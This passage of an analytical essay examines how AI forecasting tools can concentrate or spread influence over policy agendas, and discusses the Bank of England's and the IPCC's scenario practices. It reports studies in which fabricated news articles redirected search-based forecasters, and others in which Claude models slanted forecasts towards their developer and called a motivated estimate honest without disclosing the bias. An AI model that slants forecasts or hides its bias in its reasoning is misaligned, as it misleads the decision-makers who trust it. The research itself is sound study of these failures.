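Traders have a strong reason to avoid monoculture, since nobody profits from a forecast that everyone else has. Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* shows how a different forecast can be useful even when it is less accurate than the market. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. Its forecast therefore contained information that the price did not reflect.

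A fund can profit if its system correctly puts an event's chance at 50% while a contract paying $1 if the event happens trades at 40 cents. If every trader ran the same system, the price would already be 50 cents, leaving no profit. Bridgewater's researchers note that widely available AI forecasters may make markets harder to predict later. A fund can therefore publish its methods, as they did, and still have good reason to keep its current forecasts private.

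So the public may never see the most independent forecasters. Some of their information still gets out, because the fund's buying pushes the public price towards 50 cents. But this only works for events that people trade on, and no fund has a reason to bet on whether Chicago's buses will run every five minutes.

### Shared mistakes, market power and steering

Suppose the true chance that a new bus lane will cut traffic is 20%. All the leading models underestimate it by 8 points, and the vendor of one tool takes off another 5 to please a car maker. That tool gives 7% and its rival gives 12%. An alderman who compares them can see the 5 points of deliberate slant but not the 8 points of shared error, so she will probably conclude that 12% is right.

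The correlation between tools makes it easier for a user to notice when one has been steered. If two tools normally agree to within a point or two, a gap of 5 points is suspicious, whereas the same gap between two human experts would be unremarkable. But the comparison fails if the company that trained the tools' shared underlying model did the steering, because both forecasts would move together. It is therefore worth paying for a second tool built on a different company's model, and worth vendors saying which model they use.

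Exposing the other 8 points requires a forecast based on different evidence, such as one from a traffic engineer, a count of cars on a similar street, or a model trained on other data. Breaking up the largest AI company wouldn't help if its successors trained on the same text.

Market power can be a problem even when the forecasts are accurate and honest. If most city governments use one vendor, its default questions and settings affect all of them, and the vendor has what Hardt and colleagues call performative power. A city can protect itself by keeping the right to switch, storing its questions in a form that another tool can read, or running an open model itself. Legislators can avoid repeating the mistake they made with credit ratings by not writing any one tool's score into law.

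Even with ten independent tools, a city official can steer the forecast by wording the question so that only road charges can succeed. All ten tools will then favour road charges.

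## Whether accuracy scores would expose a slanted forecaster

A vendor can slant its forecasts and still pass the usual accuracy tests, which also leave out many of the questions that ministers and donors care about. If slanting reliably lowered a tool's scores, customers would leave, because vendors compete on accuracy. The view that forecasts set agendas would then lose its fourth premise, that nobody notices a slant.

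### Calibrated and slanted

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. If he investigates thoroughly, she convicts 30% of defendants. If he uses a cruder investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, she convicts 60%, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

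A forecasting vendor could slant its forecasts to influence a minister. Suppose she often has to decide whether to act against a possible crisis, such as a bank failure. Crises follow in 30% of cases, and she acts if the forecast is 50% or more. For simplicity, assume the tool can predict every crisis perfectly. If the tool reports the truth, she acts in 30% of cases. But the vendor also sells emergency planning and would like her to act more often. It could set the tool to return 50% for every real crisis and for an equal number of cases where no crisis would follow, and 0% for the rest.

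| Forecaster | Forecasts in ten typical cases | Minister acts in | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful tool | 100% in three, 0% in seven | 30% of cases | 0 |
| Slanted tool | 50% in six, 0% in four | 60% of cases | 0.15 |
| Someone who always says 30% | 30% in all ten | no cases | 0.21 |

The slanted tool is perfectly calibrated, because crises follow half of its 50% forecasts and none of its 0% forecasts. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15, which beats the 0.21 that anyone could get by always forecasting the historical average. The minister's staff would have good reason to think the tool works. They could discover the problem only if a rival vendor forecast the same cases and scored well below 0.15, and even then they might conclude that the rival was more skilled rather than that their own vendor was slanting its forecasts.

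The minister gains nothing from this tool. Without it she would never act, and she would be right in the 70% of cases where no crisis came. With it she is right in half the cases where she acts and all the cases where she doesn't, which is still 70% overall. Demanding more certainty doesn't help much either. If she acts only on forecasts of at least *t*, the vendor can still get her to act in 0.3/*t* of cases, which is 50% when *t* is 60% and 40% when *t* is 75%.

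The prosecutor in this model can't change his findings, whereas a vendor can. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that a well-informed vendor can still do as well as the prosecutor if the minister checks the tool's calibration over many forecasts and ignores the tool when it fails. The vendor can't exaggerate freely, but it can blend strong forecasts with weak ones so that the blended forecasts are right on average but less informative.

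Their example is a place where each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, a vague forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% also passes their calibration test, while a bold one who says 100% or 0% fails it. Yet the vague forecaster's Brier score on those days, where lower is better, is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the bold one and 0.16 for the honest one. A user who checked only calibration would therefore accept the vague forecaster, the least accurate of the three.

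The Brier score penalises vagueness, but it is an average, and a vendor may want to slant only a few forecasts. If a tool answers 1,000 questions a year and the vendor moves five of the forecasts by 10 percentage points, the expected score worsens by 5 × 0.1² / 1,000, or 0.00005. On FutureSearch's own benchmark, the gap between its best system and Claude Opus 5 is 80 times as large. A checker could score the suspicious forecasts separately, but if the tool returns 7% whenever the unslanted figure is 12%, the checker would need about 100 settled forecasts of that kind for an even chance of noticing.

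### What ForecastBench measures

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, does give rival systems the same 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. A program writes half of them from templates, using public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half come from four forecasting platforms: Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These "market questions" have included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Few vendors would have a reason to slant their answers to questions like these.

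*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark and reported that the models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, early 2026) extrapolated the trend and projected parity in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute announced parity that July. A system from the start-up Cassi AI ranked first, and its accuracy, like that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, was too close to the superforecasters' to tell apart. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the other two companies the figure was 14 to 16%. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. The Institute cautioned that many of the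 margins of error overlap and that the results fit parity better than a win for AI.

The human scores come from the single 2024 exercise mentioned earlier. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters took part, and their score on market questions is based on the 57 that have since settled. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the Institute adjusts for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment points out that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although teams who discuss a question do better. Human forecasters have also complained about how many attempts AI systems get. The Institute tests the systems every two weeks, and one superforecaster it surveyed said that a system would eventually pass by chance, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.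 The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A bigger problem for detecting slant is that forecasters can see the market price. Dominus calculated that a system that copied the price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. When the Institute ran ordinary models without the price, they typically scored 51.5, barely more than the 50 they would get by answering 50% every time. With the price, they scored 68.1. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Copying the price isn't cheating, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them explained a forecast by writing that the current price of 36% was "about right".

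A tool can build an excellent accuracy record by staying close to market prices and still be slanted on every question that has no market price. No market has a price for Intercept or for a Chicago bus route. The vendor's own choices have the most influence on forecasts for questions like these, and a ForecastBench score is weak evidence about those forecasts.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

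Many of the forecasts that shape an agenda are never scored. Suppose Chicago's council sees forecasts for four ways of charging drivers and adopts the $9 charge. It can later count cars and compare the result with the forecast of a 12.5% fall in traffic, though it will still have to guess what traffic would have been without the charge. Nobody will find out whether the other three forecasts were right. A vendor could therefore slant the forecast for any option the council is likely to reject, without harming its own reputation.

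Alexander reports that when AI systems did badly on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tests, they seemed not to fully understand what the questions meant. The Institute's researchers have since begun to score conditional forecasts in Freeciv, the strategy game they can replay from a saved position. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested two changes, turning a civilisation into a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury, and scored models' forecasts against what followed.

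That November, a larger study with the same title tested 24 models. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused eight games and continued each one 1,000 times from that point, so they knew the true chance of every event to within a few percentage points. They asked each model for a forecast, told it one fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact changed the true chance by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. On average, the new fact didn't make their forecasts more accurate, and the forecasts typically missed the true chance by about 34 points. A forecast that ignored the fact and just used the average from other games typically missed by about 25 points, and no model did better than that.

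A forecast that gets the size of a policy's effect wrong can remove the policy from consideration as easily as one that gets the direction wrong. In the earlier example, a law requiring clean air in schools and offices raised the chance of halving colds from 5% to 25%. If a tool instead forecast 8% with the law, it would correctly show that the law helps, but a legislator would still see no reason to consider it.

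The researchers also tested causal forecasts with a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. They asked the models how many people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine on day 21. More capable models generally did better, and all 23 that answered enough questions beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, though, only 7 of 24 beat a textbook epidemic equation that used the same information. In a third simulation, which modeled growing cities, every model overestimated rare events. For events with an average true chance of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts were between 5% and 30%. A government that relied on such forecasts would probably give unlikely disasters too much space on its agenda.

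These were plain models with reasoning set low and no web search, and they saw only a written summary of each simulated world. Commercial tools might do better. But even a perfect score would be little evidence of honesty, because no vendor has an interest in which simulated civilisation wins.

### Long horizons and forecasts that come true

Yes-or-no scores can also hide errors about how large something will become. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models twelve weeks of data from historical measles outbreaks in American states and asked for a range of possible case numbers in later weeks. More capable models gave better ranges two weeks ahead. They gave worse ranges twenty weeks ahead, because they were more inclined to assume that rapid growth would continue. When the researchers scored yes-or-no forecasts instead, this problem did not show up, and in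 simulated games the more capable models even scored better.

In one of the worst errors, Claude Opus 4.6 extrapolated Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, despite noting that a currency reform might end it, and gave a middle estimate of prices about seven million times too high. But in the November study, which used the same measles records, outcomes twenty weeks ahead were above the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, so the forecasts may usually have been too low and occasionally far too high. A minister who chose a tool for epidemics by its ForecastBench score would be relying on a test that had no questions requiring a range. The Institute planned to add such questions in autumn 2026.

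Scores for forecasts about 2040 will come too late to help, and a score can even reward a slanted forecast that brings about its own outcome. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success if donors fund it, and an honest forecast of 20% persuades them to do so. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the vendor has the tool return 7% and the donors pull out, the project fails and the score is 0.07², or about 0.005. The slanted forecast scores about thirty times better because it caused the failure. Players in the laboratory game with two boxes similarly made an AI's predictions more accurate by reacting to them.

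Scores also do not measure how a tool presents its numbers. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), all seven language models tested gave different advice depending on whether the researchers described the same odds as gains or as losses. Two tools could therefore give a minister identical probabilities, earn identical scores and recommend different things. Nor do scores penalise a vendor, or a minister's own staff, for questions they never asked.

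### One fake news story

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) deliberately slanted models' forecasts. For each of 491 questions about share prices, sport, politics and the economy, they wrote a fake news story supporting an answer they had picked in advance. Given the story, models that had leaned the other way switched to that answer on 82% of the share-price questions and 74% of the questions from prediction markets. Real news articles in the same position changed the models' decisions about a third as often.

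Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's entry in ForecastBench, from their makers' published descriptions and let them search an archive containing the fake. The rebuilt systems, which search many times, found it in about nine runs out of ten, while a simple forecaster that searched once found it in about one in six. Extra research normally improves a forecast, but here it made the systems more exposed to the fake. On political questions where they had originally disagreed with the fake, the two systems switched to its side 63% and 74% of the time. The vendors' live systems search the web instead of a fixed archive, so their rates could differ.

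The fakes barely changed average accuracy. The models predicted the direction of share prices correctly 48% of the time without them and 52% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the fake happened to point the right way and fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed the wrong way. These effects cancelled out because Zhang and Stadie had to choose a direction without knowing the result. A customer comparing tools by average accuracy would have seen nothing unusual, although the tool's predictions now mostly followed somebody else's guess.

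An attack on a larger scale does show up in the scores. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models on 500 settled questions from ForecastBench. One invented article pushed 56% of the targeted forecasts across the 50% line, and it made no difference whether the article was attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website. With five articles per question, all arguing against the model's own view, one model's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. But someone who wants to influence one decision has no reason to interfere with 500 questions.

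The systems rarely flagged the invented events. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, the models questioned the invented event in only 4 to 6% of their written reasons for a forecast. The supervisor agent in Bridgewater's design noted thin sourcing in 29% of runs. It could replace the final forecast only when highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. Asking the models directly didn't help much either. They labelled 98% of the invented stories as fabricated, but also 46% of the real ones, since they had no way to check events that happened after their training.

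None of this requires control of the tool, so outsiders also have some power over its forecasts. A ministry that commissions a forecast can influence it more easily, by attaching whatever background text it likes.

### Slants from instructions and training

There is less evidence on instructions. In Lu and Zhang's study, one small model's average forecast fell from 49% to 39% when they told it to stress how often such events usually happen and gave it fewer, more relevant articles. Only 15% of the events happened, so these changes made the model more accurate. If a vendor made a similar change, its accuracy scores would improve, and a foundation with a 10% cutoff would drop more proposals without knowing why.

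Training can introduce a slant that nobody chose. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned possibly investing in an AI company. Claude models gave lower odds when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's model showed no such preference, and Google's Gemini was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google. Some models may have thought the question was about the company itself, which would make its name relevant. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic on a question about the whole industry, where the company's name appeared only as a tag on a tweet.

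Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to catch a slanted forecast. On the investment question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but hardly ever admitted that it had affected the number. In another test, models estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes after being told that an answer below 40 million would send money to a good cause. In its reasoning summary, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and went down in steps to 36 million, describing the estimate as honest along the way. Some other models openly aimed for an answer that would send the money. The final answers, which are all that most users read, generally disclosed less than the reasoning did.

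AI advice follows a similar pattern. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models after recording which side each model chose when forced to pick. Of the replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own. On public policy, three models mostly went along with the user, two usually gave no verdict, and Grok 4.6 tended to push its own side. These were matters of opinion, which have no accuracy score, so a user who switched models could get quite different advice without knowing that the models' opinions had influenced it.

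None of these experiments tested whether human users notice a slant. Other AI models read most of the reasoning, and the researchers checked samples. The closest evidence about people comes from the call workers in Allegheny County, who partly corrected for faulty risk scores but had their own information.

Asking the same question many times, with one detail changed, exposed the bias towards Anthropic. A foundation could use this method without waiting for any outcome. It could submit Intercept's proposal to a tool twenty times under Intercept's name and twenty times under the name of an invented charity, then compare the average forecasts. A consistent gap would suggest that the tool was responding to the name. But the test works only for details that shouldn't affect the forecast. If the vendor had slanted the tool against nasal sprays in general, both versions would get the same low forecast.

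## Whether a set of scenarios spreads the power that a single number concentrates

A single number can mislead a decision-maker even when nobody has slanted it. Suppose a forecasting tool gives the economy an 80% chance of growing by 3% next year and a 20% chance of shrinking by 2%. A finance minister who asks for one growth figure gets the average, 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2, or 2%. That sounds like an ordinary year, but it matches neither forecast outcome and hides the risk of a recession.

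The average also affects which policies reach her desk. Suppose her officials could spend £100 million now on a jobs scheme that would save £800 million in a recession and nothing otherwise. The expected saving is 0.2 × £800 million, or £160 million, so the scheme is worth preparing. Officials who plan for 2% growth have no reason to propose it. If they saw both possible futures, somebody would probably ask what the government would do in a recession.

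### Advice that keeps the disagreement

In "Keep It Complex" (2010), Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argued that politicians press experts for a single definitive recommendation because it lets them present a political choice as a scientific one. He wanted experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, setting out several reasonable answers and the assumptions behind each. One example drew on 63 published studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies such as coal, nuclear and wind. Individual studies gave quite narrow ranges, but together the results overlapped so much that a minister could defend very different rankings of the technologies by choosing which studies to cite.

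The economist Charles Manski makes a related complaint about what he calls "incredible certitude". In a 2011 paper he criticised the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that the previous year's health laws would cut deficits by $138 billion over a decade. Nobody could know the effect of such a large change that precisely, and Manski wanted the office to give Congress a range, which it had not done. Forecasters can nearly always produce a precise number by assuming more, but under what Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

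A single forecast about AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stayed the same, asking in different ways moved the estimates by ten to fifteen years. A minister who heard only one of these dates would be relying on whoever had picked the question.

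### Why people ask for one number anyway

Manski repeats a possibly invented story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The demand is reasonable, since many decisions require a single number. A central bank has to set one interest rate, and a foundation with forty proposals needs some way to compare them.

A number also makes forecasters accountable because people can check it against what happens, whereas nobody can score a set of futures without probabilities. The tool could attach 80% and 20% to the minister's two futures, but probabilities fit badly with the detailed stories that planners like. A story with five independent details, each 70% likely, has only a 17% chance of being right in every detail (0.7⁵). Yet psychologists have found that added detail often makes a story seem more likely, so a vivid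 scenario can win more attention than its probability deserves.

### The Bank of England drops its central forecast

The Bank of England has recently tried both approaches. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate. For many years the Bank published a central forecast for inflation with a fan chart, whose shaded bands widen over time to show the range of likely outcomes. After inflation rose above 11% in 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

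Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, as had those of other central banks. He recommended abolishing the fan charts because they had "weak conceptual foundations", added little useful information and received little attention from the public. He wanted the Bank to replace them with a written description of the risks, a record of past errors, and a few alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. These could show, for example, what would happen under a different interest rate, or if the Bank had misunderstood how wages respond to prices.

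Bernanke wanted the committee to decide each time which scenarios to publish. He also found that the Bank's ageing software and models limited its staff's ability to produce alternative scenarios. The scenarios the committee could discuss therefore depended partly on what the staff's system could calculate in time, though nobody had planned this. The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review on the day it appeared.

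In April 2026, after a war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had suggested. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) that month contained three scenarios and treated none as central. They differed mainly in the path of energy prices and in how far higher energy bills would push up wages and other prices ("second-round effects"). In Scenario A, energy prices followed the path implied by financial markets and there were no second-round effects. In B, energy prices stayed higher for longer and the effects were modest. In C, energy prices jumped again and the effects were strong. Inflation peaked at 3.6% in A, 3.7% in B and 6.2% in C.

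Two factors with three levels each make nine combinations, and the Bank published the three on the diagonal. Alan Taylor, a committee member, drew the whole grid in a speech that June. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) labelled two of the six unpublished combinations T and M.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Moderate effects | Strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the market's path | A | T (not published) | not published |
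| Stay higher for longer | not published | B | M (not published) |
| Jump and stay high | not published | not published | C |

T, for "traditional", used the assumptions on which the Bank would normally have based its central forecast, so the path readers had come to expect was one of the six left out. Taylor did not accuse anyone of hiding it, and he thought the diagonal might even be inevitable, since a bigger energy shock could itself cause bigger second-round effects. But he pointed out that anyone who saw only A, B and C would struggle to separate the effects of energy prices and wages.

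Some committee members looked beyond the published scenarios. In the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026), each member explained their vote, and three put most weight on Scenario B. Dave Ramsden weighted A and B equally, while Taylor leaned towards the area between A and the unpublished T. Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than any of the scenarios contained, and Huw Pill, the only member who voted to raise rates, thought such effects were possible. Members could draw on their own expertise and ask staff to calculate a missing path. Members of the public had the three published paths, though the explanations at least showed them that some members had considered other outcomes.

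Taylor argues more broadly that a central forecast cannot really be removed. "Even if one takes out the central forecast, it is still there," he said, because scenarios depart from some baseline, which their writers have to know. If he is right, leaving the baseline unpublished makes the power of the people who set it harder to see but doesn't reduce it. Taylor could also show that the Bank's errors between February 2025 and February 2026 had mostly run in one direction, but only because the Bank had published central forecasts to compare with the results.

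In July the Bank of England restored the central forecast, publishing it beside a milder and an adverse scenario, and warned in that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) that the three did not "reflect the full distribution of risks". By November energy prices had climbed again. The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again had a central projection and two scenarios, and the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. In April, Scenarios A and B had put inflation at around 3% at that point, and Scenario C at 5.6%. But the Bank had so far found only limited evidence of second-round effects. Britain had expensive energy without the wage and price spiral of Scenario C, a combination closer to one of the unpublished squares than to any of April's three scenarios. The spiral may still come, and the committee raised interest rates partly to prevent it.

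People wrote the Bank's scenarios using conventional economic models, but an AI forecasting tool that returns three scenarios can bundle its assumptions in the same way. A user can ask for the missing combinations in seconds, but only if she knows that the tool varied two assumptions at once.

### A thousand pathways, a few models

Even a large set of scenarios can leave power concentrated if most of them come from a few models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, classified 1,202 pathways by how much warming each would cause in its 2022 report on cutting emissions. Researchers produce such pathways with integrated assessment models, computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Most of the pathways came from a fairly small number of model families, many of them European, including REMIND from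 Potsdam, MESSAGE from an institute near Vienna, and WITCH from Italy.

The IPCC collected these pathways from research teams rather than commissioning them, and it warned that the collection was not a statistical sample of possible futures. But it reported medians and ranges, and a team that submits more pathways has more influence on a median. Suppose one team submits 60 pathways in which the world eventually removes 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and four other teams submit ten pathways each, all with 2 billion tonnes. The median of the hundred pathways is 10 billion tonnes, although four of the five teams submitted only pathways with 2 billion.

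Carbon removal is the most disputed part of the IPCC's collection of climate scenarios. Many pathways rely on growing plants, burning them for energy, and burying the carbon dioxide, a method that hardly existed outside small projects when modelers added it. Sabine Fuss and colleagues found in 2014 that 116 pathways in the previous IPCC report were likely to keep warming below 2°C, and that in 101 of them the world had to remove more carbon than it emitted at some point after 2050. A politician who looked through all 116 would have found only 15 alternatives.

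Nobody needed to favour carbon removal for this to happen, because the models look for the cheapest way to meet a target and count future costs at a discount. At a rate of 5% a year, a cost of $200 in sixty years counts as

200 / 1.05⁶⁰ ≈ $11

today. A model will therefore prefer to remove a tonne of carbon in 2080 for $200 rather than avoid emitting one now for $20. At a discount rate of 2%, the same future cost counts as about $61, and the model will make the cut now. Johannes Emmerling and other modellers tested this in 2019. Lowering the rate from 5% to 2% more than halved the amount by which emissions overshot the carbon budget. A single setting, which few ministers would have known to ask about, had a large influence on how many pathways delayed action.

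The definition of success also mattered. Many studies required only that warming be below a limit in 2100, so a scenario could exceed the limit for decades and then remove enough carbon dioxide to return below it. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, who also work with these models, criticised this in 2019 and proposed a limit on peak warming instead.

Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study how science and politics interact, argued in 2017 and 2018 that by including carbon removal on a vast scale in its pathways, the IPCC had helped to make it seem a normal part of climate policy before the public had debated whether it was feasible or fair. Their argument is close to Véliz's that predictions help to produce the future. It is difficult to test because governments had another reason to take up carbon removal. A country that promises net zero emissions must remove carbon to balance the emissions it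 can't eliminate, such as some of those from farming.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who helped lead the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, had described the modellers' role differently. He and his colleagues compared scientists to map-makers, who chart the possible routes, including their costs and side effects, and politicians to navigators, who choose among them. Beck and Mahony object that few people are likely to take a route that is missing from the map.

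Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues in India found a different omission in more than 500 of the IPCC's pathways for limiting warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. The pathways projected large gaps in income and energy use between rich and poor regions until at least 2050. Regions such as South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, which together have about 40% of the world's people, stayed below the world average. A negotiator from one of these countries who accepted the pathways as the available options would have been bargaining over futures in which her country remained relatively poor.

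The modellers reply that a cheapest pathway shows where to cut emissions, not who should pay, so rich countries could finance cuts in poor ones. The IPCC acknowledged in its summary that most pathways make no explicit assumptions about global equity. Both points are fair, but a reader who sees only the median won't see either of them. Moving money between countries would also change incomes, and so probably the demand for energy in the pathways.

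The critics had some success. In 2018 an IPCC report on 1.5°C highlighted four contrasting pathways. One buried no carbon dioxide from burning plants by 2100, because people used much less energy, while another buried almost 1,200 billion tonnes. A politician comparing the two could see more clearly than from a hundred similar pathways that relying heavily on this method was a choice. But Lorenz Keyßer and Manfred Lenzen pointed out in 2021 that the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways all assumed continued economic growth.

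Critics could find these gaps because a public database listed each pathway with the name of its model. An AI tool that writes four scenarios for a ministry normally leaves no record of the others it could have written.

### Four futures from seven prompts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, has published *Instant Scenarios*, a guide to writing scenarios with a chatbot. In it, two staff members explain that they needed scenarios for strategy meetings and had "minutes, not weeks". They spent half their time listing their own objectives, the organisations they dealt with, and outside factors such as elections. They then used seven prompts to turn this list into scenarios.

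The user provides the list in the first prompt and checks the model's understanding of the objectives in the second. In the third, the user asks for the most important changes among the organisations the user deals with that "could plausibly disrupt or redirect" those objectives, and in the fourth, for the most surprising and far-reaching changes in the wider world that could do so. In the fifth, the user asks the model to combine these into four contrasting stories with catchy names. The last two prompts produce questions for each story and a table of opportunities and threats.

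Participants in a traditional scenario workshop often choose two major uncertainties as axes and write a story for each of the four corners. In the OECD's method, the model selects what to combine, and no explanation is required. The guide encourages users to add changes from their own research and drop a story they don't want. It also tells them to check for politically sensitive ideas, but notes that the future may embarrass their organisation anyway. An official in a hurry could easily delete the most embarrassing story and keep the rest.

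The prompts also determine whose goals the scenarios address. If Chicago's transport department entered the goal of cutting traffic, it would get four stories about threats to that goal. A bus passengers' group would enter a different goal and get different stories. The group could afford to do this because the method costs almost nothing, whereas few such groups could have paid for weeks of workshops.

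George Shinkle, a professor at the University of New South Wales, says that AI is "quietly democratising foresight". The UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* also describes a mid-2025 survey by the OECD and the World Economic Forum of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The experts reported using AI mostly to analyse trends (69%), develop scenarios (63%) and scan for early signs of change (60%). Among those in companies, 93% said they had the skills to use it in this work, compared with 53% in the public sector. If that gap is typical, lobbyists may become skilled at writing scenarios before the officials they lobby do. But the respondents were specialists judging their own skills, so the figures don't show what ordinary officials can do.

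One of Shinkle's examples shows how much influence a scenario can have without a probability attached. After AI rewrote a medium-sized manufacturer's bland stories about its supply chain as a vivid worst case, a year-long blockade, the executives finally invested in local suppliers. They may have been right, but whoever asked for the vivid version had a large influence on what they discussed. This is Shinkle's own account, and nobody knows what the executives would have done if they had seen a chart instead.

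His team also offers a way to decide which scenarios deserve a response. Managers rate each from one to five on its probability, its effect on current business, its urgency and how far it would disrupt their strategy, and add up the ratings. After considering how much risk they can bear, they place each scenario in one of five categories, from "priority action" to "ignore". The total has the same problem as the 2% growth forecast, because a manager who saw only the totals would treat different scenarios alike. An unlikely but ruinous blockade might score 1 + 5 + 1 + 5 = 12, and a likely rise in shipping costs might score 5 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 12.

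### Whether language models narrow the range

Ten ministries that use similar prompts might get much the same four scenarios, even if each set looks diverse. Rival models tend to make the same forecasting mistakes, and experiments on writing suggest that the models may also make people's ideas more alike. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them see story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and enjoyable on average, but these stories resembled one another more than those written without help.

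How people use the models affects how varied the results are. In 2024, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch had GPT-4 invent cheap products for students. Its ideas were less varied than those from a group of people, but asking it to work in steps and make each idea distinct closed most of the gap. Pérez-Ortiz cites another experiment, in which a language-model assistant made people's forecasts 23% more accurate without making them less diverse. But forecasting a number leaves less room for variety than imagining a future, because a forecasting question has a right answer.

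An experiment on business decisions comes closer to what planners do. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people judged which of two start-ups would be more successful. Some could use a language model, and some had limited time. The model changed how people pictured the problem, including which factors they considered, but had no significant effect on whether they chose correctly. Its users reported more information overload and felt less ownership of the analysis. The task had only two options, so the study can't show whether officials would overlook a third. But people who feel less ownership of an analysis may be less likely to notice what is missing from it, or to defend it when a minister objects.

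None of these experiments asked officials to write policy scenarios. A useful experiment would give twenty teams the same problem, let half of them use a language model, and count the distinct causes of trouble each half identified in total.

### The value of taking part

Harford values forecasting partly for the thinking it makes people do. He cites research by the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that people who compete in forecasting tournaments tend to become less polarised in their politics. Harford's explanation is that nobody forecasts well with a closed mind. Tournament forecasts are single probabilities, so people can get this benefit from arguing over a number as well as from writing scenarios. The OECD's staff accept that scenarios written by people have a special value when the writing itself helps a group to think.

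One famous set of scenarios came from South Africa, long before language models. In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 politicians, business people, trade unionists and academics met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town. They narrowed about thirty stories about the country's next ten years to four. In one, Ostrich, the white government avoided a real settlement. In another, Icarus, a popular new government spent so much that the economy crashed. The group then presented the stories to political parties, companies and the public.

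Admirers credit Mont Fleur with helping former enemies to talk and with making the African National Congress, which won the 1994 election, more careful about spending. Critics on the left, such as Patrick Bond, saw scenario exercises of that period as a way for business to talk the movement out of redistributing wealth. Both could be right, and either way the four scenarios affected which policies seemed sensible. Most South Africans were not in the room, but the participants included some of the people the Icarus scenario was meant to warn, and they could object to it, rewrite it or ask for another. A minister reading a chatbot's four scenarios alone has no one to do this with.

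### Who chooses the futures

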